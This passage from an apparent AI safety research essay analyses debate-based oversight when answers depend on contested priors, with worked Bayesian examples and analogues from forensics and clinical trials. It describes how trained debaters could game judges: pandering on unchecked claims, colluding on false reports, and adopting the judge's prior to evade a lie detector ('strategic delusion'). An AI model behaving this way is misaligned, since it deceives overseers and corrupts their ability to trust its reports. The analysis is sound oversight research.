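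Scoring people against someone else's forecast has worked in one experiment. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues in which 1,284 people made forecasts under different rewards. Those paid for matching the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a record of unusual accuracy, did about as well as those paid for matching the outcome. Lehmann suggests that the participants may have trusted the superforecasters more than themselves, so that trying to match them was much the same as trying to be right. A debater that thinks the judge has the wrong prior does not trust the judge in this way.

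To restore honesty, the company might add a lie detector and penalise any debater whose report differs from its credence. The narrow-class debater could then report 91% and lose the debate, or adopt the 5% prior and sincerely report 34%. Training that rewards both sincerity and closeness to the judge favours the change of belief. Evans and colleagues call this failure strategic delusion, and it is one of their reasons for not relying on honesty alone. It is especially easy when a claim depends on the prior, because the debater can adopt the judge's prior without contradicting the evidence.

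### Checking only some claims

Most companies can afford a large trial for a few methods but not for all of them. Lehmann points out that this can be enough. If the company checks a claim with a fixed probability and pays nothing for unchecked claims, this multiplies the expected score by a constant, so the best report stays the same. In Lehmann's example, people would have a reason to report honestly whether they think ten studies will replicate, as long as a researcher might repeat at least one of them.

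The incentive to report honestly weakens when the company checks fewer methods. If it checks every method, a debater that has a credence of 91% but reports 34% loses 0.32 on average. If it checks one in 20, the average loss falls to 0.016, which may be too small for training to detect. Multiplying the rewards by 20 restores the average loss but makes the rewards much noisier.

The chance of a check also mustn't depend on whether the claim is true. Suppose the company eventually learns the truth about 20% of the methods that work, because engineers keep using them, but about only 5% of those that don't. A method that works is then four times as likely to be checked, so a debater's best report multiplies its odds by four. The broad-class debater does best by reporting 68% instead of 34%. In Lehmann's most extreme case, a forecaster estimates a firm's risk of bankruptcy but can collect payment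 only if the firm survives, so the best report is zero whatever the risk.

It is tempting to pay by the judge's belief whenever there is no outcome. If the debaters don't know in advance which claims the company will check, the best report is then a weighted average of their own credence and their forecast of the judge. With checks on 10% of claims and a judge who ends at 34%, a debater that believes 91% should report

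0.1 × 91% + 0.9 × 34% ≈ 40%.

If unchecked claims had earned no reward, it would have reported 91%. Using the judge to score those claims therefore removes most of the benefit of the checks.

Random checks work only for claims that someone could check. If debaters can recognise questions that will never have an outcome, they can tell the judge what the judge wants to hear on those questions and report honestly on the rest.

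### Claims that never resolve

Economists have designed many payment schemes for questions without an observable answer. Lehmann reviews more than 25 of them. The best-known ones compare people's reports with one another, and each requires something of their priors. In this table, a wagering scheme, which does use an outcome, serves as a comparison:

| Scheme | What it scores a report against | What it assumes about priors |
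|---|---|---|
| Wagering | the outcome | each person has a fixed belief, with no common prior |
| Peer prediction | another person's report | a common prior that the organiser knows |
| Bayesian truth serum | the whole group's answers | a common prior that the organiser need not know |
| Self-resolving market | the last participant's forecast | a common prior that everyone knows they share |
| Peer prediction for language models | other models' answers | a common prior, or many priors drawn independently from one population |

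Wagering suits people with different priors. In the scheme of Lambert and colleagues, each person reports a probability and stakes some money. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which builds on this scheme for language models, multiplies each person's stake by their lead over the stake-weighted average score to get their payout. With two equal stakes, the payout is half the stake multiplied by the difference in Brier scores, which is the zero-sum rule again. The usual analysis assumes what *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) calls immutable beliefs, meaning that nobody changes their mind on learning what others think.

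With a common prior, people might not bet. If rational people know that they share a prior, each infers from an offer to bet that the other has seen contrary evidence, so nobody accepts. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) suggests that a subsidy could solve this problem. But even with a subsidy, the scheme can't pay anyone until the outcome is known.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a peer prediction scheme that uses another person's report instead. Ana and Ben again share a 50% prior and have private tests that are right 80% of the time. If Ana's test is favourable, she thinks there is a 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% chance that Ben's was too. If hers is unfavourable, she thinks the chance that his was favourable is 32%. The organiser asks Ana only for her result, converts it into the matching forecast and applies the Brier score to that forecast,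 using Ben's report as the outcome. If Ben is honest, Ana expects the best score from being honest too, because she is then scored on the forecast she believes.

Now suppose Ana has a 5% prior while the organiser still assumes 50%. After a favourable test her credence is 17%, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that Ben's test was also favourable. If she reports her result honestly, the scheme gives her a forecast of 68% for Ben's test. If she falsely reports an unfavourable result, it gives her 32%, which is much closer to what she believes, so she should lie. A scheme that rewards honesty under one prior can therefore reward someone with a different prior for lying about an observation, rather than an opinion.

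Even with the right prior, Ana and Ben could do better by colluding. Each earns about 0.78 on average by reporting honestly, but would earn about 0.90 if both always reported a favourable result. Lehmann describes an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2014) in which people who played a simple version repeatedly soon learned to coordinate on false reports, and were less truthful than people paid a flat amount.

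Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum partly to prevent collusion. They considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but objected that unless honesty was already defined, the two could collude on lies that sounded consistent. Subtracting Ben's score from Ana's wouldn't fix peer prediction, because Ben's score uses Ana's report as the outcome, so she could gain by choosing a report that makes him look wrong. The subtraction was harmless in the Brier game only because neither debater could affect the other's score.

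**Bayesian truth serum**, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, removes the need for the organiser to know the prior. Each person gives an answer and predicts how common each answer will be in the group. They earn more if their prediction is accurate, and if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted. If everyone shares a prior, someone who has seen evidence for "yes" takes it as a sign that others have seen it too, so they expect "yes" to be more common than people without that evidence would predict.

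This reasoning fails when people answer differently because of their priors. Suppose everyone on a panel knows that 40% of its members use the narrow class and will say yes. They all predict 40%, and 40% say yes, so neither answer is more common than predicted. The scheme then pays the same for either answer, so nobody has a reason to report their own view. According to Lehmann, the scheme makes it easy to check whether people share a prior, but no published study has reported checking this, and data from similar surveys show that priors often differ widely.

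Most experiments on the scheme told participants only that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining how it worked. This statement did improve honesty, but Lehmann regards the experiments as tests of the statement rather than of the payments. We can learn little from them about debaters in training, which adapt to the rewards they receive.

In the self-resolving market of Srinivasan and colleagues, people forecast one after another, each seeing all the earlier forecasts. After every forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last forecast is then used in place of the outcome, and earlier participants are paid according to how far they moved the market's forecast towards it. The last few participants get a flat fee instead, so everyone paid by score forecasts several steps before the end. The last forecaster therefore has plenty of evidence that those participants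 lacked, and one person's lie would have little effect on the last forecast. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium, and if everyone repeats the same number, those paid by score earn nothing.

Their proof assumes that everyone has the same prior and that people's private evidence is independent once the truth is fixed. Given enough evidence, the last forecast will be close to the truth even if the prior was poor. But if the only evidence is the test with a likelihood ratio of 10, and later participants hold the 5% prior, the market will close at 34%. An early participant whose credence is 91% then earns the most by reporting 34%.

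*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to train AI systems. Several models answer a question, and a separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the increase in log probability. An informed answer should help the expert predict what other models will say, including their mistakes.

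Their experiment used four copies of an 8-billion-parameter model and an expert about one-sixtieth of that size. After training the model to deceive, they used peer-prediction scores to retrain it, which restored most of the lost accuracy. The same expert did worse when it judged the answers directly, as did a judge with seven billion parameters. The result is encouraging for weak supervision, but every question had a known correct answer, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the answer depends on the prior.

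Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using peer prediction in practice, and they prove a second theorem without it. If the priors of the answering models and the experts are drawn independently from one population and differ by a bounded amount, honesty is approximately an equilibrium when there are enough models and experts. A lie that suits one expert's prior will then do badly with others.

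The theorem's guarantee may take a large number of models and experts. Suppose there are two possible answers, some members of the population give one of them a probability of 5% and others 50%, and the company wants 95% confidence that no model can gain more than 0.1 by lying. The theorem's formula then gives over 1,500 answering models and as many experts. Fewer might be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number rather than a minimum. Independence may be harder to achieve, because a thousand copies of one model count as a single draw. Copies do satisfy the earlier theorem's assumption of a shared prior, but because they share it, their agreement can't show that the prior is good.

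The theorems also cover only a model that lies without colluding with others, and Qiu and colleagues leave collusion largely to further research. Even if the scheme works perfectly on a panel in which 40% believe yes and 60% believe no, the company will learn that split and still have to choose an answer.

### Stated confidence levels

Irving and colleagues make a more modest proposal for uncertain arguments, which is that debaters state their confidence in each point. They add that the idea needs experiments because people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

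This helps in a dispute about priors because it divides a credence into parts. The narrow-class debater might say that it is 99% confident that the test result is genuine, 80% confident that the record of ablation tests leaves out few failures, and 60% confident that the narrow class is the better guide. The company could audit the test and the record and score the first two statements with a proper scoring rule, but it has no comparable way to score the third.

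Yet that number greatly affects the answer. A debater who is 60% confident in the narrow class and 40% in the broad one has a prior of 32% for the method, which a likelihood ratio of 10 raises to 82%. With the same likelihood ratio, a debater only 10% confident in the narrow class would reach 51%. If an opponent objects that 60% is overconfident, the judge can compare it only with the judge's own view of the two classes.

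Experimenters have measured overconfidence in debating models, and it is easier to detect across many claims than in one. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it assigns a 90% probability turn out to be true. Evans and colleagues count calibration as part of truthfulness in a broad sense. But both debaters could be calibrated and still give different probabilities for the same claim. One could say 34% for every claimed improvement that passes the company's test, while the other says 91% for those that also survived ablation tests.

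The Brier score can separate the two debaters if the company checks a random sample of methods that survived ablation tests. On those methods, the narrow-class debater would gain 0.32 per question on average. If the record had omitted many failures, as the broad-class debater suspects, the sample would reveal them, and the broad-class debater might score better. When the company has too few methods of the relevant kind to check, each debater can honestly state its confidence, but neither number is easier to dispute than the prior behind it.

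## Can the judge's idealised prior be the standard?

If a debater's confidence in a reference class can be checked only against the judge's own view, the company could use the judge's idealised prior as the standard. This is the prior the judge would hold after ideal reflection. An honest debater would then defend the answer that follows from that prior, whatever the debater itself believes.

Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell suggested a similar target for human feedback in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). People's immediate answers may be biased or ignorant, so Irving and Askell hoped that debate would reveal what people would conclude after more reflection.

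This reading is appealing partly because it could work even if permissivism is true. There may still be a fact about which of the permitted priors a particular judge would settle on.

Even if the judge's idealised prior is the standard, the rules might not reward debaters for defending it. Suppose the judge has a 5% prior today but would have a 20% prior after reflection. With a likelihood ratio of 10, the honest answer is 71%, while the judge's current prior gives 34%. In a feature debate before the unreflective judge, a debater that said 71% would lose about 0.36 to an opponent that said 34%. Honest play can be an equilibrium only if the debate moves the judge to the view it would reach after reflection, or if the rules allow for the judge's present mistakes.

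### Three kinds of idealisation

"Ideal reflection" could mean correcting the judge's errors, giving the judge all the background evidence that the AI has, or letting the judge think until their views stop changing. These can lead to different answers. Here is an invented judge in the training-method example, with each change added to the ones above it:

| State of the judge | Prior | Posterior |
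|---|---|---|
| Has misread the record of all claimed improvements | 2% | 17% |
| Has corrected the misreading | 5% | 34% |
| Also knows that 10 of 50 methods with a similar mechanism worked | 20% | 71% |
| Has also thought about reference classes until their view settled | 32% | 82% |

The answer changes from no to yes when the judge learns about the 50 similar methods. So if a company told debaters only to defend the judge's "idealised" answer, that instruction wouldn't settle whether they should say yes or no.

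Debate works well for correcting errors, because a debater can point to the line that the judge misread. A debater can also supply evidence by citing the 50 methods, without making the judge read everything the AI has read. The danger is counting evidence twice. If the AI's background evidence already includes the favourable test, the judge's "prior" is really 34%, and applying the likelihood ratio of 10 again would wrongly raise it to 84%.

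Settled reflection is harder to check. If a debater tells the judge "you would move from 20% to 32% if you thought about this for a year", the judge has no record to consult, and nobody will spend a year thinking to test the claim.

### Learning the prior

Christiano (2020), in *Learning the prior*, proposes a way to combine a person's prior with more evidence than that person could read. A neural network already has a prior of a sort, because many networks would fit the same training data and the training method favours some of them, such as those with small weights or that are easy to find. Christiano thinks none of these preferences comes close to the ideal beliefs of a person who has learned from the data.

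Suppose *D* is a large set of past questions *x* with known answers *y*, and the company wants answers to a new set of questions. Christiano's idea is to search for a background text, *Z*, that would help a person answer them. It might contain forecasting models, assumptions and numerical estimates. The simplest version works like this:

1. A person reads a candidate text and says how plausible it is, without looking at the data. This gives Prior(*Z*).
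2. The person takes the text as true and predicts the answers to some of the past questions, one at a time. A model *f* learns to imitate these predictions.
3. A search finds the text *Z*\* with the highest value of

   log Prior(*Z*) + Σ log *f*(*y* | *x*, *Z*),

   where the sum covers every question and answer in *D*.
4. The person uses *Z*\* to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a model learns to imitate those answers so that it can answer the rest.

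The formula is Bayes' rule in log form. The first term is the person's prior for the text, and the sum measures how well the text predicts the data. The person never has to absorb the whole data set.

*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Beth Barnes, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some in the new photographs are on grass. One text describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. Another is an instruction to answer "husky" when the bottom half of the picture has many white pixels. Both texts fit the labelled photographs, and an ordinary network might learn either rule. A person finds the first much more plausible, so it gets the higher score, and it also gives the right answer for a husky on grass.

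Suppose, with invented numbers, that both texts give a probability of 0.9 to the correct label of each of 100 photographs. Each then scores 100 × ln 0.9, or −10.5, on the data. If the person gives the wolf text a prior of one in a hundred and the snow text one in a million, adding the log priors makes their total scores −15.1 and −24.4. The snow text would need much better predictions to win. If it gave every correct label a probability of 0.99, its total would rise to −14.8, slightly above the wolf text's.

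The same method can settle some disputes about reference classes. In a hypothetical record of 1,000 past training methods, 50 worked. These were 20 of the 40 that survived ablation tests and 30 of the other 960. A text that gives every method a 5% chance scores −198.5 on this record. A text that gives the survivors a 50% chance and the others about 3% scores −161.2. The first text would come out ahead only if the judge's prior favoured it by a factor of more than a quadrillion.

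But the broad-class debater's complaint was that developers don't publish their failures, and the record can't settle that. Compare these two texts:

- "The record is complete, and half of the methods that survive ablation tests work."
- "Only 5% of the methods that survive ablation tests work, but developers publish every success and only one failure in 19."

If the second text is true, five of every 100 survivors work, and developers publish those five along with five of the 95 failures. Half of the published methods then work, as they would if the first text were true. The two texts imply posteriors of 91% and 34% for the new method, but they fit the published results equally well, so only the judge's prior can favour one over the other. Christiano allows *Z* to express uncertainty between hypotheses, so a judge who finds the first text three times as plausible as the second could keep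 both. The prior for the method would then be about 39% and the posterior 86%.

Learning the prior thus adds evidence to the judge's view, but the judge must still say how plausible the background assumptions are. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more plausible, since they would struggle to give a probability for either. But small errors could compound in a long text. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims and the judge gives each a probability of 98% when 99% would be right, the judge's probability for the whole text will be too low by a factor of about 25,000.

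### Using debate to judge the background text

A text containing everything an advanced AI had learned would be far too long for anyone to read. Christiano suggests treating it as a library and having two models debate what to predict if everything in the library is true. They could cite short passages to the judge as needed. He would also use debate, or a related method called amplification, to assess how plausible the library is.

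This brings back the problem the idealised prior was supposed to solve, because the debates about plausibility also need an honest strategy, and the theorems define honesty only relative to some ground truth. Christiano acknowledges that debate would now have to implement the "right" prior, though he thinks it already had to in order to answer ordinary questions correctly. He regards this as a slightly higher bar for debate, but implementing the right prior is most of the difficulty in answering the question about unpublished failures.

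Christiano also says that the approach may fail "for fundamental philosophical reasons". In a later comment he was more doubtful about the practical side, because the background text might have to look a lot like a neural network's weights to compete with an ordinary network, and it is unclear how a person could read that.

One possible solution Barnes discusses is to let *Z* be a neural network with written notes about what each part does. A false note could label a snow detector as a husky detector and fit the training data just as well. The hope is that a person would notice that this "husky detector" responds to snow even in pictures with no ears or tail, and would find the note implausible. *Notes on Learning the Prior* treats the whole idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan, and says the central issue is how to represent the background knowledge.

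### A judge who makes a limited number of errors

Another approach leaves the judge as they are and looks for a debate that gives the right answer in spite of some mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models the judge as an oracle

*H*: *X* → Δ*Y*,

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* the set of answers, and Δ*Y* the set of probability distributions over answers, since this oracle too may answer at random. He then assumes that the oracle is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions drawn from some distribution *μ*:

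Pr*ₓ*~*μ*(*H*(*x*) is wrong) ≤ *ε*.

Nobody needs to know which questions these are. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob also chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction *ε* of the questions drawn from *μ* as unreliable. Whenever a marked question goes to the oracle, he may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that would survive errors on any such set of questions.

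This protects the judge from false statements. If Alice's statement is false, Bob can mark the questions the oracle really gets wrong and correct the answers. The debate then goes as it would with a perfect oracle, and Alice loses, provided the underlying procedure works when the oracle makes no errors. But Alice will also lose with some true statements.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and *ε* is 1%, so Bob can mark ten. If Alice's case depends on a single answer, Bob marks that question and wins. If it depends on the majority of 21 separate checks, all of them favourable, she still wins 11 to 10 even if he reverses ten.

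To use this model for a prior-relative claim, we have to define what it means for the judge to be wrong about a prior. On this reading, the judge is wrong when their answer differs from the one they would give after ideal reflection. The assumption is then that the actual and idealised judges disagree on at most a fraction *ε* of the questions.

In the training-method example, the conclusion can depend on one question, whether the prior is above 1/11. If Alice argues that the method probably works, Bob can mark that question and change its answer to no. If she argues that it probably doesn't, he can change the answer to yes. So Alice can't establish either conclusion, which is safe but leaves the honest debater no way to win, even if ideal reflection would lead the judge firmly to one of them.

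Mistakes about priors are also likely to cluster. If a judge trusts the wrong reference class, they may get every question that depends on it wrong. Suppose they get 30 of the 1,000 questions wrong this way. The judge's error rate is then at least 3%, Bob can correct only ten of the 30, and a false statement that rests on the other 20 may win.

Irving points out a further difficulty with choosing *μ*, which could describe either the questions people normally answer or those that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. People might be wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions, but debaters could learn to ask almost exclusively about that 1%. A company can observe which questions its trained debaters ask, but it still has to assume that the judge's error rate on those questions is low.

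Bob's marking rule would also be far too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. The judge can ask Cliff whether he would reject a question and rewind him before asking the next, as Guan and colleagues do with their prover. The judge can check that Cliff doesn't reject too many questions by trying this on random ones from *μ*. However, Cliff would have to work out in advance which answers to distrust anywhere in the argument, and Irving doesn't know how to avoid this.

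### Setting the error bound

In a comment on Irving's proposal, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions a judge would have to answer have no known correct answers to compare with the judge's.

Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as larger teams with more expertise and more time. If they also know *μ*, which he said is hard, they can compare these answers with the ordinary judge's and learn something about *ε*. Alternatively, they could raise *ε* until the debates stop making progress on the tasks they care about, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing".

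Comparing judges with better-resourced teams is a practical way to measure part of the gap between an actual and an idealised judge. Suppose a judge and an expert team differ on 4% of questions, and the team is right each time. If both also get another 3% wrong because they rely on the same poor reference class, the judge's true error rate is 7%, but the comparison shows only 4%. The method detects errors that more time and expertise would remove, but misses errors caused by a prior that the experts share. Irving's fallback sets *ε* by what the company can afford, so it gives no evidence about the error rate.

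Dai also doubted that many interesting questions have arguments robust enough for Alice to win. He imagined replacing the human oracle with one that says whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops but can't prove it. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on that program, so Bob can mark all of them, leaving none for Alice to use. Irving's reply didn't address this example.

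The example assumes that Bob chooses which questions to mark after he sees the topic of the debate. Irving's protocol allows this, because it starts with the question and then saves the copy of Bob. The same thing happens with a prior. Very few of the questions that people normally answer concern the success rate of one kind of training method, so even a small *ε* may let Bob mark every one that matters.

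### Why slow philosophy is a problem

Dai raised a broader worry in the online discussion of the safety case by Buhl and colleagues. Debate might confront judges, or models that simulate them, with questions unlike any they have considered. People can often handle such questions by doing philosophy, but philosophy is slow and may be hard for a machine to learn. If judges need decades to form a sound view about reference classes, debaters can't simply report that view in an afternoon.

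Irving replied that he broadly agreed. He planned to assume that people are right most of the time about familiar questions, and to find protocols that report uncertainty when a debate moves too far from those questions. He also hoped to turn parts of a subject into formal rules, so that the debate would depend less on human answers. He accepted that if debaters couldn't work up from familiar questions to the ones that matter, the method could not compete with less careful ways of training AI.

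Dai answered that nobody can quickly become confident that such a formal rule is right. He gave decision theory and Solomonoff's prior as examples of formal proposals that looked good at first but turned out to have flaws. He also thought that the conclusions human philosophy reaches depend on the path it takes, because people accept bad arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Human philosophy seemed to him too fragile to withstand AI systems that push hard for particular conclusions.

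Irving compared the imperfect theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but reliable within known limits. A judge who knows only Newton's theory could still follow an argument that a question involves speeds at which nobody has tested the theory. Debaters could likewise show that a question lies outside where the judge's methods work, even if they couldn't teach the judge a better method. People would then have to do without some of what the AI knows. Irving thought this might be acceptable unless success required perfect answers, for example in a contest between AI systems.

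Dai objected that we can see the philosophical theories fail on some questions but can't formally say where they are reliable. This objection seems right about priors. Physicists know the range of speeds at which they have tested Newton's theory, but we know of no similar range within which people choose reference classes well. A company could try to establish such a range by scoring judges' priors against later results, but it would again have to choose which methods to count.

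Another participant in the discussion wanted to separate questions whose true answers take a lot of computation to find from questions that have no true answer and call for a subjective decision. They put much of philosophy in the second group and saw choosing a prior in decision theory as a kind of moral deliberation. If the choice between 5% and 50% is also of this kind, reflection creates a prior rather than discovering the right one, and another way of reflecting might create a different one.

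### Where reflection ends

The order in which a judge considers arguments could affect the result. Suppose the judge hears two principles about reference classes: using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, and distrusting any record whose authors chose what to publish. If the judge accepts the second principle first, the record of ablation tests no longer counts as reliable. The broad class is then the narrowest one with reliable statistics, so the judge settles on 5%.

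If the judge hears about narrow classes first, they may adopt the 50% prior and come to rely on published ablation tests. When someone then tells them to distrust selective records, they may reject the principle as too strict because it would rule out nearly every record in the field. Neither judge has made an obvious mistake, and further thought might not change either view.

This can happen when an argument changes the standards by which the judge assesses the next one. It couldn't happen if reflection were just Bayesian updating with fixed likelihood ratios, because order would then make no difference. Each debater would notice this and try to present its own principle first. Kovařík and Carey's check, which reverses the speaking order, could at least detect the problem.

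Judges may also reach different idealised priors because they started with different standards. Correcting errors and sharing evidence should bring many of them closer together, but if permissivism is true, nothing guarantees that reflection will bring them into full agreement. Commenting on Irving's proposal, Roger Dearnaley similarly asked whether the process by which AI systems study human values has one stable end point or several, and how anyone would choose between them. If 60% of an idealised panel would still use the broad class and 40% the narrow one, the company would have to choose its judge before it could say which answer was honest.

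Even when reflection has a single end point, the judge doesn't know what it is. Suppose that after seeing the favourable test, the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that reflection would lead to the answer 34% and a 40% chance that it would lead to 91%. If the judge trusts reflection, their present probability that the method works should be

0.6 × 34% + 0.4 × 91% ≈ 57%.

So the judge's best present answer to whether the method probably works is yes, even though they would more likely answer no after ideal reflection. To win, a debater should argue yes if the debate is about whether the method probably works and no if it is about what the judge would conclude after ideal reflection, even with the same evidence and the same judge.

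The judge's 60% is also a prior, but about their own future thinking. A debater could try to change it by describing how other experts came to favour the narrow class, and an opponent could reply that those experts were unusual. The judge would then have to decide which group of experts they most resembled.

### When the guarantee carries over

The proof for doubly-efficient debate holds for every oracle, so it also holds for an imaginary oracle that gives the judge's idealised answers. If a company could consult that oracle, an honest debater would win by defending the idealised prior. In practice, the company can consult only actual judges and models of them. The guarantee carries over to the idealised prior if four further assumptions hold:

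- The judge's reflection leads to the same answer whatever order the arguments come in. It needn't lead to one exact prior. If every path ended between 20% and 50%, the answer would always be yes, because the whole range lies above the break-even prior of 1/11.
- If there are several judges, their idealised priors all give the same answer, or the company has decided whose to use.
- On the questions that debaters actually ask, the judge's answers rarely differ from the idealised ones, and the full argument tree gives the same result despite these differences.
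- The honest debater can find arguments that show the judge what reflection would show them, within the length of a debate.

A company also has to show that its model of the judge is accurate. UK AISI's online version of the safety case separates the systematic error of human judges from the error of the model that simulates them. If people differ from their idealised answers on 3% of the debaters' questions, and the model differs from people on 2%, the model could be wrong on as many as 5%. The model's error may be easier to check than the judges' error, because researchers can compare the model's answers with people's.

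For the human part, UK AISI suggests comparing people's judgements with known answers in subjects such as mathematics, and looking for familiar biases in subjects where no answers are known. It warns that results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects, that people may have biases nobody has noticed, and that it is hard to say how small the error must be. These tests are most useful when idealisation means correcting the judge's errors. They are less useful when it means giving the judge all of an AI's evidence, and almost no use when it means giving the judge a year to reflect.

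The assumptions are plausible for some questions about priors. If a judge has misread a record, or hasn't heard of 50 similar methods, a debater can show them the relevant page, and the judge's prior will move most of the way to the idealised one. A debater that defends the judge's better-informed answer of 71% should then beat one that appeals to the original 5% prior. If the judge has read everything and still has to choose between two reference classes, the debater can only predict what the judge would decide. UK AISI expects the prover-estimator protocol to return no answer when small changes in probability would alter the result, so it may return none here. But that safeguard depends on the judge being unsure. If the judge is firmly and wrongly committed to the broad class, their "no" would be stable, and a debater that defended the idealised answer would lose.

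## Does it help to disclose how the answer depends on the prior?

A debater can leave the choice of prior to someone else and tell the judge how the answer changes with it. In the training-method example, it would report the likelihood ratio, the posterior under each prior that somebody seriously defends, and the break-even prior of about 9%. The company then only has to decide whether the prior is above or below 9%, which even someone who can't choose between 20% and 40% can do.

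*Bayesian methods in HTA*, a British report on assessing health technology, similarly treats Bayesian analysis in general as a way of turning an initial opinion into a final one, rather than as a source of the single correct inference.

### Why the conditional claim has a ground truth

If the evidence permits several priors, the question of whether the method probably works may have no correct answer. But the statement "with a prior of 5% and a likelihood ratio of 10, the posterior is 34%" is true whichever prior is right, and someone who holds a 50% prior can check the arithmetic and agree.

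This restores a condition of doubly-efficient debate, that the procedure must decide the question. The condition failed when the panel was evenly split between the two priors. Suppose the company asks that panel whether the method probably works for someone with a 5% prior. Judges from both halves will say no if they do the arithmetic correctly, so the procedure decides the question.

The debaters can also check each part of the disclosure separately. The test's power and false-positive rate determine the likelihood ratio, the two records determine the two frequencies, and Bayes' rule then gives the answer for each frequency. If a debater misstates any of these, its opponent can refute it, so the argument for an honest equilibrium applies again.

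The disclosed answer is also less sensitive than a yes or no to small changes in the likelihood ratio. For a judge with a prior of 9%, raising the likelihood ratio from 10 to 11 changes the answer from no to yes, but it moves the break-even prior only from 9.1% to 8.3%.

However, the company has to ask the new question. If it keeps the old one and scores debaters by how far their answers are from the judge's belief, they get no credit for disclosing how the answer depends on the prior. Someone also has to judge which priors are serious enough to include, because that can't be calculated.

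### Leaving the prior to the jury

Forensic scientists already divide the work this way. In its *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes tells experts to report how probable their findings are under each side's account of events, not how probable the accounts are. A DNA expert may say that a match is a million times more probable if the blood came from the defendant than if it came from someone else, but not that the odds are a million to one that it came from the defendant.

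People easily confuse the likelihood ratio with the probability of guilt. Aitken and Taroni (2008), in *Fundamentals of statistical evidence*, repeat an example from the statistician John Darroch. A town has 20,000 men who could have committed a crime, and 200 of them are miners. A trace at the scene shows that the criminal was a miner. About 1% of the innocent men are miners, so the evidence that a suspect is a miner has a likelihood ratio of about 100. But only one of the 200 miners is guilty, so the chance that a given miner is guilty is 1 in 200.

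A judge who hears only "the likelihood ratio is 10" may mistakenly conclude that the odds are 10 to 1 that the method works. Those are the posterior odds only if the prior is 50%, so stating the ratio alone can favour the narrow-class debater. This is a good reason to state the posteriors and the break-even prior too.

In the English case of *R v Adams*, the defence tried to give a jury the whole calculation. Denis Adams stood trial for rape. His DNA matched the attacker's and he lived locally, but the victim did not pick him out at an identity parade, and a former girlfriend gave him an alibi. The defence suggested prior odds of 200,000 to 1 against guilt. It treated the failed identification as nine times more probable if he was innocent, and the alibi as twice as probable. The two sides disagreed about how rare the DNA profile was. Assuming that the guilty man's DNA would certainly match,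 the figures give these results:

| Chance that an innocent man's DNA would match | Odds of guilt | Probability of guilt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 million | 56 to 1 | 98% |
| 1 in 20 million | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 2 million | 0.56 to 1 | 36% |

The jury convicted Adams. The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial and criticised the use of Bayes' theorem. A second jury convicted him, and the court dismissed his second appeal and criticised the method more strongly.

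In *Regina v Adams*, the court objected that jurors who broadly agree about the weight of the evidence might still choose different figures. They could presumably settle the difference only by averaging, which would reflect nobody's view. This objection applies directly to a panel of judges in a debate. The court also thought the calculation would confuse jurors. A judge model or a calculator can remove much of that confusion, but not the disagreement over figures.

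The court did not reject the narrower practice of reporting the strength of the DNA evidence. Three months later, in *Regina v Doheny, Adams*, which concerned a different Adams, it gave a model direction for juries. The trial judge tells jurors that the defendant belongs to a small group of men who share the DNA profile, and they decide on all the evidence whether they are sure that he left the stain. This gives jurors much of the information in a likelihood ratio without asking them to use a formula.

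### The sceptic and the enthusiast

The same problem arises in clinical trials, because doctors often start with different expectations of a treatment. Spiegelhalter, Freedman and Parmar (1994), in *Bayesian Approaches to Randomized Trials*, argue that there is no reason to pick a single prior when reporting a trial. They recommend showing the results for a "community of priors" and define two standard priors as reasonable bounds for it.

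The sceptical prior centres on no difference between the treatments. It gives only a small probability, such as 5%, to a benefit larger than the one the trial's designers hoped to detect. The enthusiastic prior centres on that hoped-for benefit and gives the same small probability to the new treatment being worse. In a trial with the usual 5% significance level and 90% power, the sceptical prior has the same weight as a quarter of the planned data would have if that data showed no difference.

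Spiegelhalter and colleagues give a rule for when to use each prior. The people monitoring the trial should check whether the results would convince the sceptic if they suggest an effect, or the enthusiast if they suggest little or no effect. The trial stops early only if the data are strong enough to overcome the prior of someone inclined to doubt them.

A trial of neutron therapy for pelvic cancer illustrates the use of more than one prior. Before seeing any results, ten clinicians and physicists gave on average a 26% chance that the therapy was better by enough to recommend it. A second prior, from earlier trials, was much more pessimistic. After 59 deaths, the results favoured conventional radiotherapy, and even starting from the clinicians' prior, the chance of a worthwhile benefit was only 0.4%. The organisers stopped admitting patients. They didn't have to decide which prior was better,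 because both led to the same conclusion.

A company could use a prior of 5% for its sceptic and 50% for its enthusiast. The evidence would need a likelihood ratio above 19 to convince the sceptic that the new method probably works, or below 1 to convince the enthusiast that it probably doesn't. The test's ratio of 10 does neither, but the company can calculate how much more evidence it needs. One more independent result with a ratio of 2 would raise the sceptic's probability to 51%.

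### Working backwards from the conclusion

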